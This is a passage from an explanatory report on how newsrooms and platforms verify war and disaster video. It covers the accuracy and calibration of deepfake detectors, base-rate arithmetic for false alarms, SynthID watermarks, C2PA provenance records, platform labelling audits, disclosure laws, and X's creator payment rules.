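The oldest version had never trained on those generators but still did fairly well. The two newer versions had trained on other clips from the same families of generators, so the improvement shows how well BitMind catches up with known generators, but not how well its detector recognises unknown ones.

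In a second test, closer to real use, the researchers ran the April version on 17,039 AI-generated videos that participants had made more than two months after its release. It caught 80 percent of them at the 50 percent threshold. The set contained no genuine videos, so the test could not measure how often the software wrongly flags real footage.

Open detectors also improve with suitable training. Chandra and colleagues retrained open detectors on 60 percent of the 2024 collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.82, slightly above that of the best commercial one. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung used better training settings to bring a simple open detector to 81 percent accuracy on still pictures, compared with 82 percent for the best commercial tool.

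After retraining, the accuracy gap between fully generated videos and the others shrank from 21 to 5 percent. But the gap for alterations outside the face grew from 17 to 35 percent, so the detectors had improved mostly on other kinds of fake.

Combining detectors can help because they fail on different kinds of fake. Miyachi and Uys tested this on about 97,000 still pictures with 31 kinds of fake. Each of the four networks in their image detector had an AUC below 0.85 on at least two kinds, and one scored 0.21 on a set of face swaps. Together, the four scored at least 0.85 on every kind. But on heavily shrunk or compressed pictures, the combination did worse than its best network because the weaker ones lowered the average.

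The evidence supports retraining, but developers can train a detector on a new generator's output only after the generator is released and they have collected enough of that output. Hoaxers can use the generator on the day it comes out. Even after all its updates, the April 2026 version of BitMind's detector caught only 24 percent of the 2024 fakes at the strict threshold.

### What does a score of 99 percent mean?

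A score of 99 percent doesn't mean that there is a 99 percent chance the clip is fake. In BitMind's detector, the score comes from the difference *d* between the number for "fake" and the number for "real":

score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 4.6 gives 99 percent. The result is always between 0 and 100 percent, but a score of 99 percent does not guarantee that 99 of every 100 clips with that score are fake. Developers can calibrate scores to match the actual share of fakes in a test set, but BitMind does not do this after training.

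Miyachi and Uys found that in the 2024 collection, around 87 percent of the items that scored about 65 percent were fake, so the detector was too cautious. On a large set of face pictures, many of them compressed or shrunk, the detector was far too confident, and its scores differed from the actual share of fakes by 48 percentage points on average.

A well-calibrated score can still mislead a newsroom that receives a different mix of real and fake clips than the detector was tested on. Suppose a desk checks 1,000 videos with a detector that catches 58 percent of fakes and flags 14 percent of genuine clips, as BitMind's did at the 50 percent threshold. If half the videos are AI-generated, it flags 290 fakes and 70 genuine clips, so 81 percent of the flagged clips are fake. If one in ten is AI-generated, it flags 58 fakes and 126 genuine clips, so only 32 percent of the flagged clips are fake.

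A very high score is stronger evidence than one just above the threshold, but how much stronger depends on how often genuine clips also get such a score. Suppose 20 percent of fakes and 0.5 percent of genuine clips score 99 percent or more, which makes such a score 40 times as common among fakes. If one clip in ten is fake, there are nine genuine clips for each fake, so the odds that a clip with this score is fake are 40 to 9, a probability of about 82 percent. If one in a hundred is fake, the odds are 40 to 99, or about 29 percent. A newsroom can't do this calculation from the score alone, because it would also need to know how often fake and genuine clips like its own score that high.

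### How newsrooms use detectors

#### The tower in Riyadh

On 18 November 2026, a Houthi attack on Riyadh damaged the Public Investment Fund Tower. The next day an account on X posted a video of the skyscraper and asked Grok whether the attack was confirmed or AI-generated. The video was fake even though the attack was real, a possibility the question did not include.

Lead Stories' *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026) describes how the American fact-checking site combined three pieces of evidence:

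- A reverse image search found no established news organisation using the video, although several had covered the attack.
- Hive put the chance that the clip contained AI-generated content at 99.4 percent.
- Google's SynthID tool found an invisible watermark and reported that somebody had made or edited the video with Google AI.

The search result is weak evidence by itself, since a genuine bystander's video might not have reached a newsroom yet. Hive's 99.4 percent score is stronger evidence, but it comes from a model and could be a false alarm. The watermark is the most specific evidence, because Google's own tools added it. The EBU notes that SynthID recognises only content made with Google's tools and may fail on heavily compressed files, so a clip in which it finds no watermark could still be fake.

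The three findings support each other because they could be wrong for different reasons. Compression could cause a false result from Hive, but it would not add a Google watermark. A second detector trained on similar data would have added less evidence, because it could make the same mistake as the first.

#### The BBC's own detector

The BBC has been building its own detector instead of relying only on commercial ones. Bayliss (2025), in *Deepfake detection for journalism*, explains that the BBC's research department wanted control over the data and the results, especially for confidential material. Selected BBC Verify journalists tested the prototype, which the department trained on more than a million partly altered pictures, a kind of fake that detectors often miss.

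As of November 2025, the working tool handled still images, and video detection was in early experiments. BBC Verify's journalists had told the researchers that they urgently needed a tool for video. The BBC was also making its own test videos, because other companies had already used many public collections for training. A commercial detector might score well on a public test because it had been trained on the same clips.

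Investigators who use detectors still need other evidence. Ganguly, of the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that she doesn't rely on any single flaw in an image or any single source.

### Why a detector can't catch misattributed video

Misattributed video, like the Houla photograph, contains nothing for a detector to find. A detector should give the video of the 2015 warehouse fire a low score, whatever its caption. Most re-edited video should also score low, because every frame is still genuine if somebody swaps a shot of protesters with one of police.

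Detectors flag some genuine footage as fake, and old clips have often been compressed and reposted for years. A false alarm on such a clip can do more harm than a low score, because a journalist who accepts the result might report that a real fire never happened.

For this reason, it makes sense to run a reverse image search before a detector. If the search finds no earlier copy, a detector's score can add some evidence.

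## What do watermarks and provenance records add?

Watermarks and provenance records give checkers evidence that they can't get by examining the picture, but only for files that have them. If a checker finds an AI tool's watermark in a video, the tool almost certainly made or altered at least part of it. A valid provenance record shows which device, program or organisation signed a file and whether anybody has changed the file since. Most genuine footage has no such record, and a fake may have no readable watermark, so a checker who finds neither learns very little about whether the video is genuine.

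### How a watermark works

SynthID is Google's watermark for AI-generated content. When a Google tool generates a video, it adds a signal to the pixels and sound that people can't see or hear. A matching checker can later look for that signal. Because the checker relies on the signal and not on how artificial the video looks, a flawless fake is no harder to detect than a clumsy one.

Finding the watermark doesn't show how much of a video is artificial. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a positive result means Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file. If a witness films a real flood and uses an AI tool to remove a parked car from the shot, the video could carry the watermark even though the flood happened. Google's chatbot Gemini therefore lists the parts of a video where it found the watermark.

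Google also tells users that if Gemini finds no mark, Google's AI did not make or edit the file. This claim is too strong, because Google acknowledges on the same page that the checker may miss a watermark after many alterations, and some people remove marks deliberately. OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion when it finds nothing, which is safer.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 videos, of which 100 are AI-generated, and its checker can read a watermark in 40 of those 100. One genuine video also has a watermark because of a small AI edit. Of the 41 marked videos, 40 are AI-generated, so finding a mark raises the probability that a video is AI-generated from 10 percent to about 98 percent. Of the 959 unmarked videos, 60 are AI-generated, so finding no mark lowers the probability only to about 6 percent.

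### Which tools add SynthID, and who can check for it?

Google adds SynthID watermarks to images, video and audio from its own tools. OpenAI announced SynthID for images on 19 May 2026 and for some audio on 31 July, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), which doesn't mention SynthID in video. OpenAI used visible watermarks and Content Credentials for its video generator, Sora.

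Search Engine Journal reports that NVIDIA uses SynthID for video from its Cosmos models. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also names the South Korean company Kakao as a partner and lists Apple as coming "soon". The named partners don't include Kling or Runway, two of the generators that produced the fake crisis footage in the test by Liang and colleagues.

For over a year, only selected testers could use SynthID Detector, Google's website for checking files. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The table compares SynthID Detector with other companies' checkers, using the companies' own pages and an EBU overview.

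| Checker | Whose AI content it recognises | Does it accept video? |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao | Yes |
| Gemini's SynthID check | Google | Yes, if shorter than 90 seconds |
| OpenAI's checker | OpenAI | No |
| Meta's checker | Meta, which has its own watermark | Yes, up to 50 MB |
| TikTok's checker | TikTok and other ByteDance tools | Yes, up to 100 MB |

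A verifier rarely knows which tool made a clip and may have to try several checkers. Meta's checker can also miss Meta's own output. In a July 2026 Reuters analysis cited by the EBU, it failed to recognise some of the company's images after a common edit.

### Two fakes that carried the mark

A video shared on Facebook on 21 May 2026, five days after the Unite the Kingdom march in London, appeared to show a huge protest in Britain and an interview with a man in the crowd, who complained about energy bills and immigration. It got more than 3,000 reactions. Full Fact's *Cost of living protest video is AI generated* reports that both the footage and the audio contain a SynthID watermark.

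Checking both helps, because one can be real when the other is not, as with the video of Netanyahu speaking Farsi. Full Fact also slowed the interview down and saw flags in the background morph into each other. The aerial shot of the crowd looked like central London but did not match any real place there.

Full Fact says SynthID marks content made with Google or OpenAI tools. OpenAI had announced it for images two days before the post, but not yet for audio, so this video probably came from a Google tool.

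The other fake appeared on Instagram on 16 November 2026, after a Ukrainian drone attack on the Kerch Strait Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea. The caption claimed the attack had damaged the road in at least two places and deformed the arch over the shipping channel. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) describes running the clip through SynthID Detector, which found Google's watermark, and through Hive, which rated it 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated.

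Lead Stories then compared the clip with an Associated Press photograph. The real crossing has a railway bridge on the right, but the fake showed a road bridge with a different structure there. The damage in the clip also changed between scenes. A reader can check these contradictions without trusting Google or Hive.

### How a provenance record works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, while a provenance record is data attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, OpenAI and the BBC, develops the main standard for these records. A camera, an editing program, an AI tool or a publisher can add a record.

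Suppose a witness films a flood in Porto on a phone that signs video. The phone does four things:

1. It writes statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. They might include the time of recording and the fact that the video came from a camera.
2. It calculates a hash of the video and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that it never shares. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the private key can produce it.
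4. It attaches the record to the video, along with a certificate that links the public key to the camera app.

The certificate matters because anybody can create a pair of keys. C2PA (2025) explains that recognised certificate authorities vouch for the signers, as they do for secure websites.

When the newsroom opens the file, its software goes through the checks set out in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification:

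1. It checks the signature, to make sure nobody has changed the record and that the signer is on a list of trusted ones.
2. It checks the time-stamp, which shows whether the certificate was valid when the phone signed.
3. It checks whether the authority has since withdrawn the certificate.
4. It checks the statements, and the records of any earlier files that went into this one.
5. It calculates the hash of the video again and compares it with the one in the record.

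If somebody changes one frame after signing, the last check fails, but the failure doesn't show that the change was dishonest. A program that can't update the record will also break the match, and Google notes that Gemini may reject a record because of a software bug or an unsupported version of the standard.

If an editor trims the flood video in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new signed record to the shorter version and lists the original as an ingredient. Verification software usually can't recalculate the original's hash later, because the new file doesn't contain the whole original. It relies on the check the editing program made at the time, so the newsroom has to trust that program as well as the phone.

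### What does a valid record prove?

A valid provenance record supports a file's stated origin but doesn't show that its caption is true. C2PA states that "provenance information alone cannot tell you" whether content is true or accurate. If someone uses a phone that signs video to film actors staging a burial, the resulting file will still have a valid record.

Still, provenance records could help with misattributed video, which detectors and watermarks can't catch. If a phone had signed the footage of the 2015 warehouse fire in China, a trusted date in the record would have contradicted every later caption. But this works only if the record includes the date and survives reposting. The old footage that people reuse today also comes mostly from cameras that didn't sign their footage.

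It is normal for a file to have no provenance record. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, then explains that nobody should assume anything about a file just because it has no record.

### Which phones sign at capture?

Google announced in September 2025 that its Pixel 10 phones would sign every photo taken with their camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain that the phones keep the signing keys in a security chip. The phones also have a clock that the user can't change, so they can time-stamp a picture offline. This could help a witness during an internet shutdown, though the clock works only while the phone stays switched on.

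Pixel phones now appear to sign video too. Search Engine Journal reports that Meta will use Content Credentials on Instagram to label photos and videos shot on Pixels as camera-captured. Signed video matters more for eyewitness footage than signed photos do, but few of the world's phones are Pixels.

Apple introduced its own system with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. MacRumors' *Apple Details How Reference Image Proves a Photo is Real* (2026) describes it as a way to show that an iPhone's camera took a photo at a specific time and that nobody has edited it. The article describes this for photos, not video. Before the system's release, Cult of Mac reported that it apparently did not use the C2PA standard. If so, newsrooms may need separate tools to check pictures from the two companies' phones.

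### Did provenance help during the Iran war?

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that provenance "isn't yet a factor" in the information around the war. Most phones don't sign pictures, most AI models don't add provenance records to their output, and most platforms don't show users the records that do exist.

A valid provenance record from a phone's camera would have been a strong reply to people who dismissed genuine pictures from the Minab school. Alimardani thinks widely used records could give authentic footage a verifiable chain of custody but would not stop false material from spreading.

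The BBC supports provenance records partly because its own work has been faked. In April 2022 a fake video with the BBC's logo blamed Ukraine for a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in Donbas. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC. Signed records let viewers confirm that a report came from the BBC. But a missing record doesn't prove that a clip is fake, because a genuine report can lose its record when somebody reposts it.

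The BBC has also tried adding records to other people's pictures. *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust* (Marcus, 2024) describes a limited trial in which BBC Verify's journalists checked images by hand, and the BBC signed their notes and attached them to the images. A story about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti included some of these images.

This approach works even when the witness's phone doesn't sign footage, so it is more practical than waiting for everyone to buy a phone that does. But the signature only proves that the notes came from the BBC. If the BBC had signed the Houla photograph in 2012, the signature would have secured the record of its check, even though the check was inadequate.

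### Risks to people who film

A record that helps a newsroom trust a video could also help the police find the person who filmed it. The time and place of recording may be enough to identify someone filming alone from a window above a protest.

C2PA's core standard doesn't require a name, and it allows information to be redacted. In C2PA's own example, a human rights defender films police violence and sends the file to an organisation, which removes the defender's details before passing it on. The defender has to trust the organisation because it receives the details first.

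A less obvious danger is that signing keys can identify a witness. If a phone signed everything with the same key, somebody could connect an anonymous protest picture to a holiday photo the owner had posted under their real name. Lynch and Hanna write that the Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for every image. They add that Google confirms the phone and camera app are genuine without asking who the user is, and keeps no log of internet addresses that could identify the person. These promises cover only Google's system, so a witness using another company's camera would have to find out how it handles keys.

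People whose phones can't sign footage face the opposite problem. C2PA says it doesn't want a two-tier system in which unsigned media are always trusted less. But Lynch and Hanna describe Google's aim as sorting media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. If editors or courts start to judge honesty by that division, a witness in Minab with an old phone and anyone who turns signing off for safety will be at a disadvantage.

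### Do platforms keep and show the information?

Newsrooms often find video on social media, where the provenance record may already be missing. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large platforms. All eight removed the record that identified the clip as synthetic. Only YouTube added a warning, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The loss of these records is another reason to ask the uploader for the original file.

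A platform can still read a record during upload and label the post. Indicator, the outlet that Mantzarlis helped found, has audited platforms' labelling twice. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

For Indicator's March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same platforms. *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from IPTC, a body that sets technical standards for news, explains many of the labeling failures. Google and OpenAI disclosed the use of AI in C2PA records, while Meta used a simpler tag in the file's metadata, and few platforms read both.

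| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | What the platform recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Google's and OpenAI's records, but not Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's records and Meta's tag, but not Google's records |
| YouTube | About 50% | OpenAI's records, but not Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About 33% | Not Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 14% | Meta's tag on some images, but no C2PA records |

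LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised content from two of the three companies, which would explain why both scored about two-thirds. The platforms therefore failed largely because they didn't read information that was there, and they could fix that without any advance in detection. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. The published figures combine images and videos, so they don't show how often platforms label AI-made video.

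Labelling only some AI content can mislead people. Lynch and Hanna mention research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see such labels wrongly assume that everything else is real. At Instagram's rate, six out of every seven AI-made images in the test would have gone unlabelled, and people making that assumption would have taken them for real. The assumption would also make a misattributed video more believable, since AI labels aren't meant for real footage.

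In May 2026, Meta announced a label for camera-captured media, which could help a genuine witness. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee on 28 July, according to C2PA.

### What does the law require?

Companies that make AI generators now have legal duties in California and the European Union. The California AI Transparency Act, delayed from January, took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to AI systems available in California with more than a million monthly users. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) explains that companies that make these systems must offer a free tool for checking whether their own systems made or altered a file. They must also build machine-readable disclosures, and in many cases visible ones, into AI-made images, video and audio, according to Compliance Week.

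Similar rules in the EU's AI Act began to apply on the same day. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that 82 organisations had signed the part of an EU code of practice that commits them to building a checker. Other companies offering AI tools in the EU had until 2 December to make their output detectable in some way.

Compliance was poor at first. Indicator and WITNESS looked at 13 companies large enough for the California law to cover. Seven did not appear to have a dedicated public checker, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

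California's first duties cover the makers of AI tools. Duties for device manufacturers and the large platforms where people see the results will follow in 2027 and 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). State authorities can impose penalties, but members of the public can't sue under the law. Someone who wants to deceive can also look for a generator that ignores the rules, or repost an old video without using AI.

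## Can automated checking keep pace with uploads?

Whether automated checking can keep pace with uploads depends on the task. Software can process videos as quickly as people upload them, but it makes too many mistakes to separate true from false on its own. For some videos, the evidence needed to decide isn't available to software or people.

| Task | Main limit |
|---|---|
| Processing every upload | Computing cost and access to the files |
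| Producing flags precise enough to act on | Error rates |
| Reaching a verdict fit to publish | Missing evidence |

### Processing every upload

Platforms usually convert videos on upload, so they could run a detector or search for copies at the same time. If the software needed one second of processor time per video, TikTok's roughly 464 million daily uploads would occupy about 5,400 processors around the clock. A company of TikTok's size could afford that many processors, but a newsroom couldn't.

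X already searches for copies on a large scale. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had found 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest cycle (Сизов, 2026, *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент*). Bier didn't say how long the cycle lasted, and X also looks for copied text, so the number doesn't show how many videos X can match in a day.

More thorough checks take more work. The system that Yu and colleagues tested on EVID-Bench could search for and examine up to six other videos for each suspect clip. A platform could do that much more easily for a few thousand clips than for every upload. Newsrooms also have trouble getting the files, because the platforms hold them.

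### Why rare fakes lead to so many false alarms

A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all the videos that are fake:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, *r* is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and *f* is its false-positive rate.

Suppose a platform receives a million clips and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, are fabricated. A detector that catches 90 percent of fakes flags 9,000 of them. If its false-positive rate is 5 percent, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 other clips, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, it wrongly flags 990 clips, and about 90 percent of its flags are correct.

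The table shows the work for analysts who spend half an hour on each flag.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Analyst-hours | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% | 29,250 | 3,656 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% | 4,995 | 624 |

The more precise detector cuts the work by 83 percent, but checking its flags still takes 624 shifts. Even with no false alarms, checking the 9,000 correct flags would take 4,500 hours. To save much more time, a platform would have to ignore some flags or act on them without human review. If it automatically labelled every flagged clip as fake, it would mislabel 990 clips with the better detector and 49,500 with the worse one.

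#### How close are real detectors?

Openly available detectors are far from either set of numbers. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 10,000 clips, including footage of crime, disasters and war. It re-encoded each clip between one and 20 times to imitate reposting, and included genuine footage with camera faults, such as an autofocus that keeps readjusting, because these can resemble the faults in generated video.

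With thresholds that flagged 1 percent of genuine clips, the best detector, WaveRep, caught 14.1 percent of the fakes. On the million clips in the example, it would catch 1,410 fakes and miss 8,590. It would also flag 9,900 other clips, so 12 percent of the clips it flagged would be fake.

If one clip in 100 is fake, a detector must be about 891 times as likely to flag a fake clip as a genuine one for 90 percent of its flags to be correct. WaveRep was 14 times as likely, and BitMind's commercial detector was 24 times as likely on the videos from 2024. Liu and colleagues didn't test commercial detectors, so some may do better on their clips, but both of these results are far below 891.

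A platform can't assume that its false-positive rate will stay the same, either. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) tested detection methods that were set to flag 5 percent of the genuine clips in their own benchmarks. When run on six public collections of real video, every method flagged at least 15 percent of the clips in at least one collection. In the example, a 15 percent rate would produce 148,500 false flags and reduce precision to under 6 percent.

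A video's frame rate can change the result of automated checking. The detector ReStraV reads 24 frames, and if a video has only three frames a second, most of those frames are repeats. Footage from an old security camera might cause false alarms for the same reason.

#### Narrowing the pile first

Triage before scoring can raise the base rate. Suppose the platform first selects 20,000 of the million clips because they make a claim about a current event and are spreading quickly. If 2,000 of these are fabricated, the base rate rises from 1 to 10 percent. The detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate now correctly flags 1,800 clips and wrongly flags 900. Its precision is 67 percent, and checking all 2,700 flagged clips takes 1,350 hours, or about 169 shifts.

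The detector has not improved, and it never checks the other 8,000 fakes. That may be acceptable if hardly anyone is watching them, but an obscure clip can become popular within a day, so a platform would need to keep running the filter as view counts change.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a similar example involving impersonation in calls. Its hypothetical defence stops 90 percent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of legitimate interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6 percent if one interaction in 100 is an attack, but 8.3 percent if one in 1,000 is. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, a form of triage.

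Triage can also raise a detector's error rate, because genuine clips of a war are more likely than the average upload to be dark, shaky and compressed. If the false-positive rate doubled to 10 percent on the selected clips, precision would fall from 67 to 50 percent.

None of these calculations covers misattributed video, which would add to the number of false clips without adding to the correct flags.

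### When the evidence is missing

When software correctly flags a video, a newsroom has reason to investigate, but to publish a verdict it usually has to explain where the footage came from or what it really shows. The original may no longer be online, the witness may be unreachable and the satellite company may be withholding its images. Faster software would not have identified the missile that hit the school in Minab, because no known video shows it clearly.

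AI models that search can find some of this outside evidence, but Yu and colleagues warn that a model which simply summarises a suspect video may search for the false story instead of the true one. Their system therefore prompts the model to identify which details are probably authentic and search for those. Even so, models often focused on irrelevant details or stopped searching before they could explain the whole deception.

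More computing power can extend a search that stopped too soon, but it can't recover a deleted post. Software that finds nothing should therefore be able to label a video "unconfirmed", as a human investigator would.

### Reusing a verdict

One human verdict can cover many posts if software recognises copies of the same footage. The Fake Video Corpus contains 5,195 near-duplicates of 380 videos, or almost 14 copies of each. At half an hour per post, checking the whole collection by hand would take about 2,790 hours. Checking only the 380 videos and spending a minute to confirm each match would take about 277 hours (190 for the videos and 87 for the matches), or roughly 90 percent less.

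The saving would probably be smaller for ordinary uploads, because fact-checkers tend to investigate videos that spread. It would also be smaller for a desk that already recognises old footage quickly and spends most of its time on harder clips.

Software should store what a person found out about the footage, not just the word "false". A few of the copies that Papadopoulou and colleagues collected were attempts to debunk the original, and a system that copied the verdict to every match would label those as false too. Software can compare a record such as "warehouse fire, China, 2015" with each new caption. A caption that places the footage in Tel Aviv would contradict the record, but one marking the anniversary of the Chinese fire would not.

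Reusing earlier checks helps much less with newly generated clips. Once somebody has investigated a clip, software can match reposts of it in the same way. But a person who enters the same prompt 14 times gets 14 different clips. Even if they all show a burning tower, their frames won't match the way copies do, so each clip may need its own check.

Platforms can sometimes deal with many generated clips at once by finding the person behind them. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake War Videos Spread via Hacked Accounts on X* (2026) describes a user who hacked 31 accounts to post fake videos of the Iran war. X acted against the accounts, so it didn't have to wait for each video to be checked. This works only if the platform can connect the accounts, and the footage still needs checking because the real owner of a hacked account may have posted genuine videos.

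### Will automation catch up?

Miyachi and Uys, who built BitMind's detector, think developers can keep up with new fakes by continually retraining their software. In their own results, the video detector's scores improved with each update, which gives this view some support. But those scores don't measure how many fakes it catches when false alarms are kept very rare, as they must be when checking a million uploads.

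Retraining also can't recover traces that no longer exist. Liu and colleagues found that WaveRep's AUC fell from 0.93 to almost 0.5, the score for random guessing, within five re-encodings. They recommend training detectors on reposted video and combining fine traces with evidence from motion and meaning. They suggest that detection from the picture alone may have reached its limits, and see watermarking as one way forward.

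Models that search offer a better reason for optimism. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 54 percent of the false points in EVID-Bench, and its successor, GPT-5.5, found 61 percent. The score also rose on harder cases, such as videos with shots in a misleading order, where it went from 46 to 55 percent. Newer models may do better still.

The same two models improved from 10 to 17 percent on clips with an AI-generated segment. The score is low and the videos were deliberately hard, but the result fits the pattern that search helps most when there is an original to find. Automation therefore has a better chance of catching up with recycled and re-edited footage than with new fabrications.

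### How far behind do checkers have to be?

Alexios Mantzarlis told the Reuters Institute that fact-checkers, journalists and platforms will always be "playing catch-up" because each side keeps responding to the other, but that they don't have to be "miles behind". He advises journalists who can't reach a place to use the AI tools available and to publish what they know and don't know before verification is complete. For example, a newsroom could report within an hour that a clip shows the right street but that its date is unconfirmed, even if confirming the date takes two more days.

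Debunked videos in the Fake Video Corpus kept reappearing for months, so a fact-check that takes a week comes too late for the first viewers but still precedes most of the reposts.

With new footage, being a few hours late can matter much more. Marc Owen Jones, who studies disinformation at Northwestern University in Qatar, says in Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media* that verified information about a fast-moving war often arrives late, and false information immediately fills the gap. Two weeks into the Iran war, AI-made images and videos were multiplying faster than professional fact-checkers could debunk them, according to an AFP report in Daily Sabah, *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy* (2026).

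The delay therefore depends on whether somebody has already investigated the footage. Checkers can assess a familiar clip soon after it appears, but a burst of new clips can leave them far behind for weeks.

### Would it be easier to mark genuine footage?

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argued in December 2025 that it would be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media". According to Engadget's *Instagram chief*, he expects platforms to get worse at identifying AI content as it becomes more realistic, and suggests that camera makers sign pictures when they are taken.

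Signing footage in the camera would reduce the number of genuine clips that a detector has to judge. In the earlier example, a detector with a 5 percent false-positive rate checked a million clips. If half of the genuine clips were signed and no fabricated clip had a valid signature, the detector would make 24,750 false flags instead of 49,500, and its precision would rise from 15 to 27 percent. To reach 90 percent precision, about 98 percent of genuine clips would have to be signed.

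That is a long way off. Few phones sign video today and most older footage is unsigned, so a newsroom that treated unsigned footage as suspect would reject most of the genuine video it receives. Mosseri's proposal also depends on platforms reading the records, which Instagram failed to do in Indicator's audit. Engadget objects that he gave few details of how signing would work at the necessary scale and largely left the problem to camera makers.

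### Can platforms remove the reward?

Platforms could also change what they recommend and pay for, so that fewer people make or see false videos. Emerson Brooking of DFRLab told the Reuters Institute that recommendation algorithms had been instrumental in the information conflict over Iran. Mantzarlis wants platforms to remove or label deceptive fakes, and to stop pushing obviously fake but harmful material to everyone. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* lists profit from viral posts among the causes of false content in the 2023 Israel-Hamas war, and finds many of the same conditions in the Iran war.

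#### X's rule on AI-generated war videos

X's rule of 3 March 2026 suspends payments to accounts that post undisclosed AI-generated war videos. A second violation ends the payments permanently, but the account can keep posting. 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) reports that X finds violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools.

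The early signs were poor. In mid-March, Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that his feeds were still flooded with AI-generated content about the war. One account eligible for payment posted an AI-generated clip of a supposed Iranian strike on Israel, and the clip got more views than Bier's announcement of the rule. Another account ignored Bier's request to label a video of the Burj Khalifa on fire, and that video got over two million views.

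These examples show some of the rule's limits, but not how many people it deterred, and X didn't tell AFP how many accounts had lost payments. According to researchers cited by Daily Sabah, a vast number of the people posting such videos were never in the payment scheme.

Mantzarlis called the rule a reasonable countermeasure but thought X was unlikely to achieve both high precision and high recall. People can remove metadata, and Community Notes are relatively rare. A 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that X publishes fewer than 10 percent of proposed notes. If X acts only when it has a published note or clear metadata, it should make few false accusations but will miss many fakes. If it relies on a detector instead, honest people could lose three months' income over a false alarm.

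#### Paying only for original posts

X has since replaced the whole payment scheme. According to *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026), the old scheme paid popular accounts even if they repeated other people's content or deliberately provoked anger. Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, called the old scheme's incentives "misaligned" (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*).

X's new *Original Content Rewards Program* began on 8 September 2026. Under its rules, a copied video earns nothing, even if somebody has added a filter, changed its speed or put text over it. Posts that contain disinformation or have a helpful Community Note also earn nothing.

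The rule on copies could reduce misattribution, although X introduced it to reward originality. If someone downloads footage of the 2015 warehouse fire and posts it as an attack on Tel Aviv, X can withhold payment as soon as its software finds the earlier copy, without anyone having to establish where the fire was. Software is also fairly good at matching copies.

A newly generated clip has no earlier copy, so the same rule won't catch it. X's rule on undisclosed AI video covers only armed conflicts, so X would have to use its general ban on misleading content against a fake flood. Because payments still depend on views, the new scheme could encourage some people to generate footage instead of recycling it, which would make checkers' work harder. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

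YouTube also refuses to pay for repetitive or mass-produced videos, which it has called "inauthentic content" since July 2025. Like X's rule on copies, this policy lets the platform act without checking every caption. Neither policy affects someone who posts false footage for a government or a cause and doesn't need the money.

Slowing a clip's spread reaches those people too, and does less damage than removal if the software is wrong. But with the less precise detector in the example, a platform that stopped recommending flagged clips would still hold back 49,500 that weren't fabricated, possibly including the only footage of a massacre.

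### Software that ranks and people who decide

Several organisations, including Reuters, already combine software with human judgement. An older system, Verified Pixel, gathered tools such as reverse image search in one place and ran the same tests on every image a newsroom received. In *What would an automated future look like for verification in the newsroom?*, Jochen Spangenberg of Deutsche Welle said a human would always make the decision because "someone has to be responsible".

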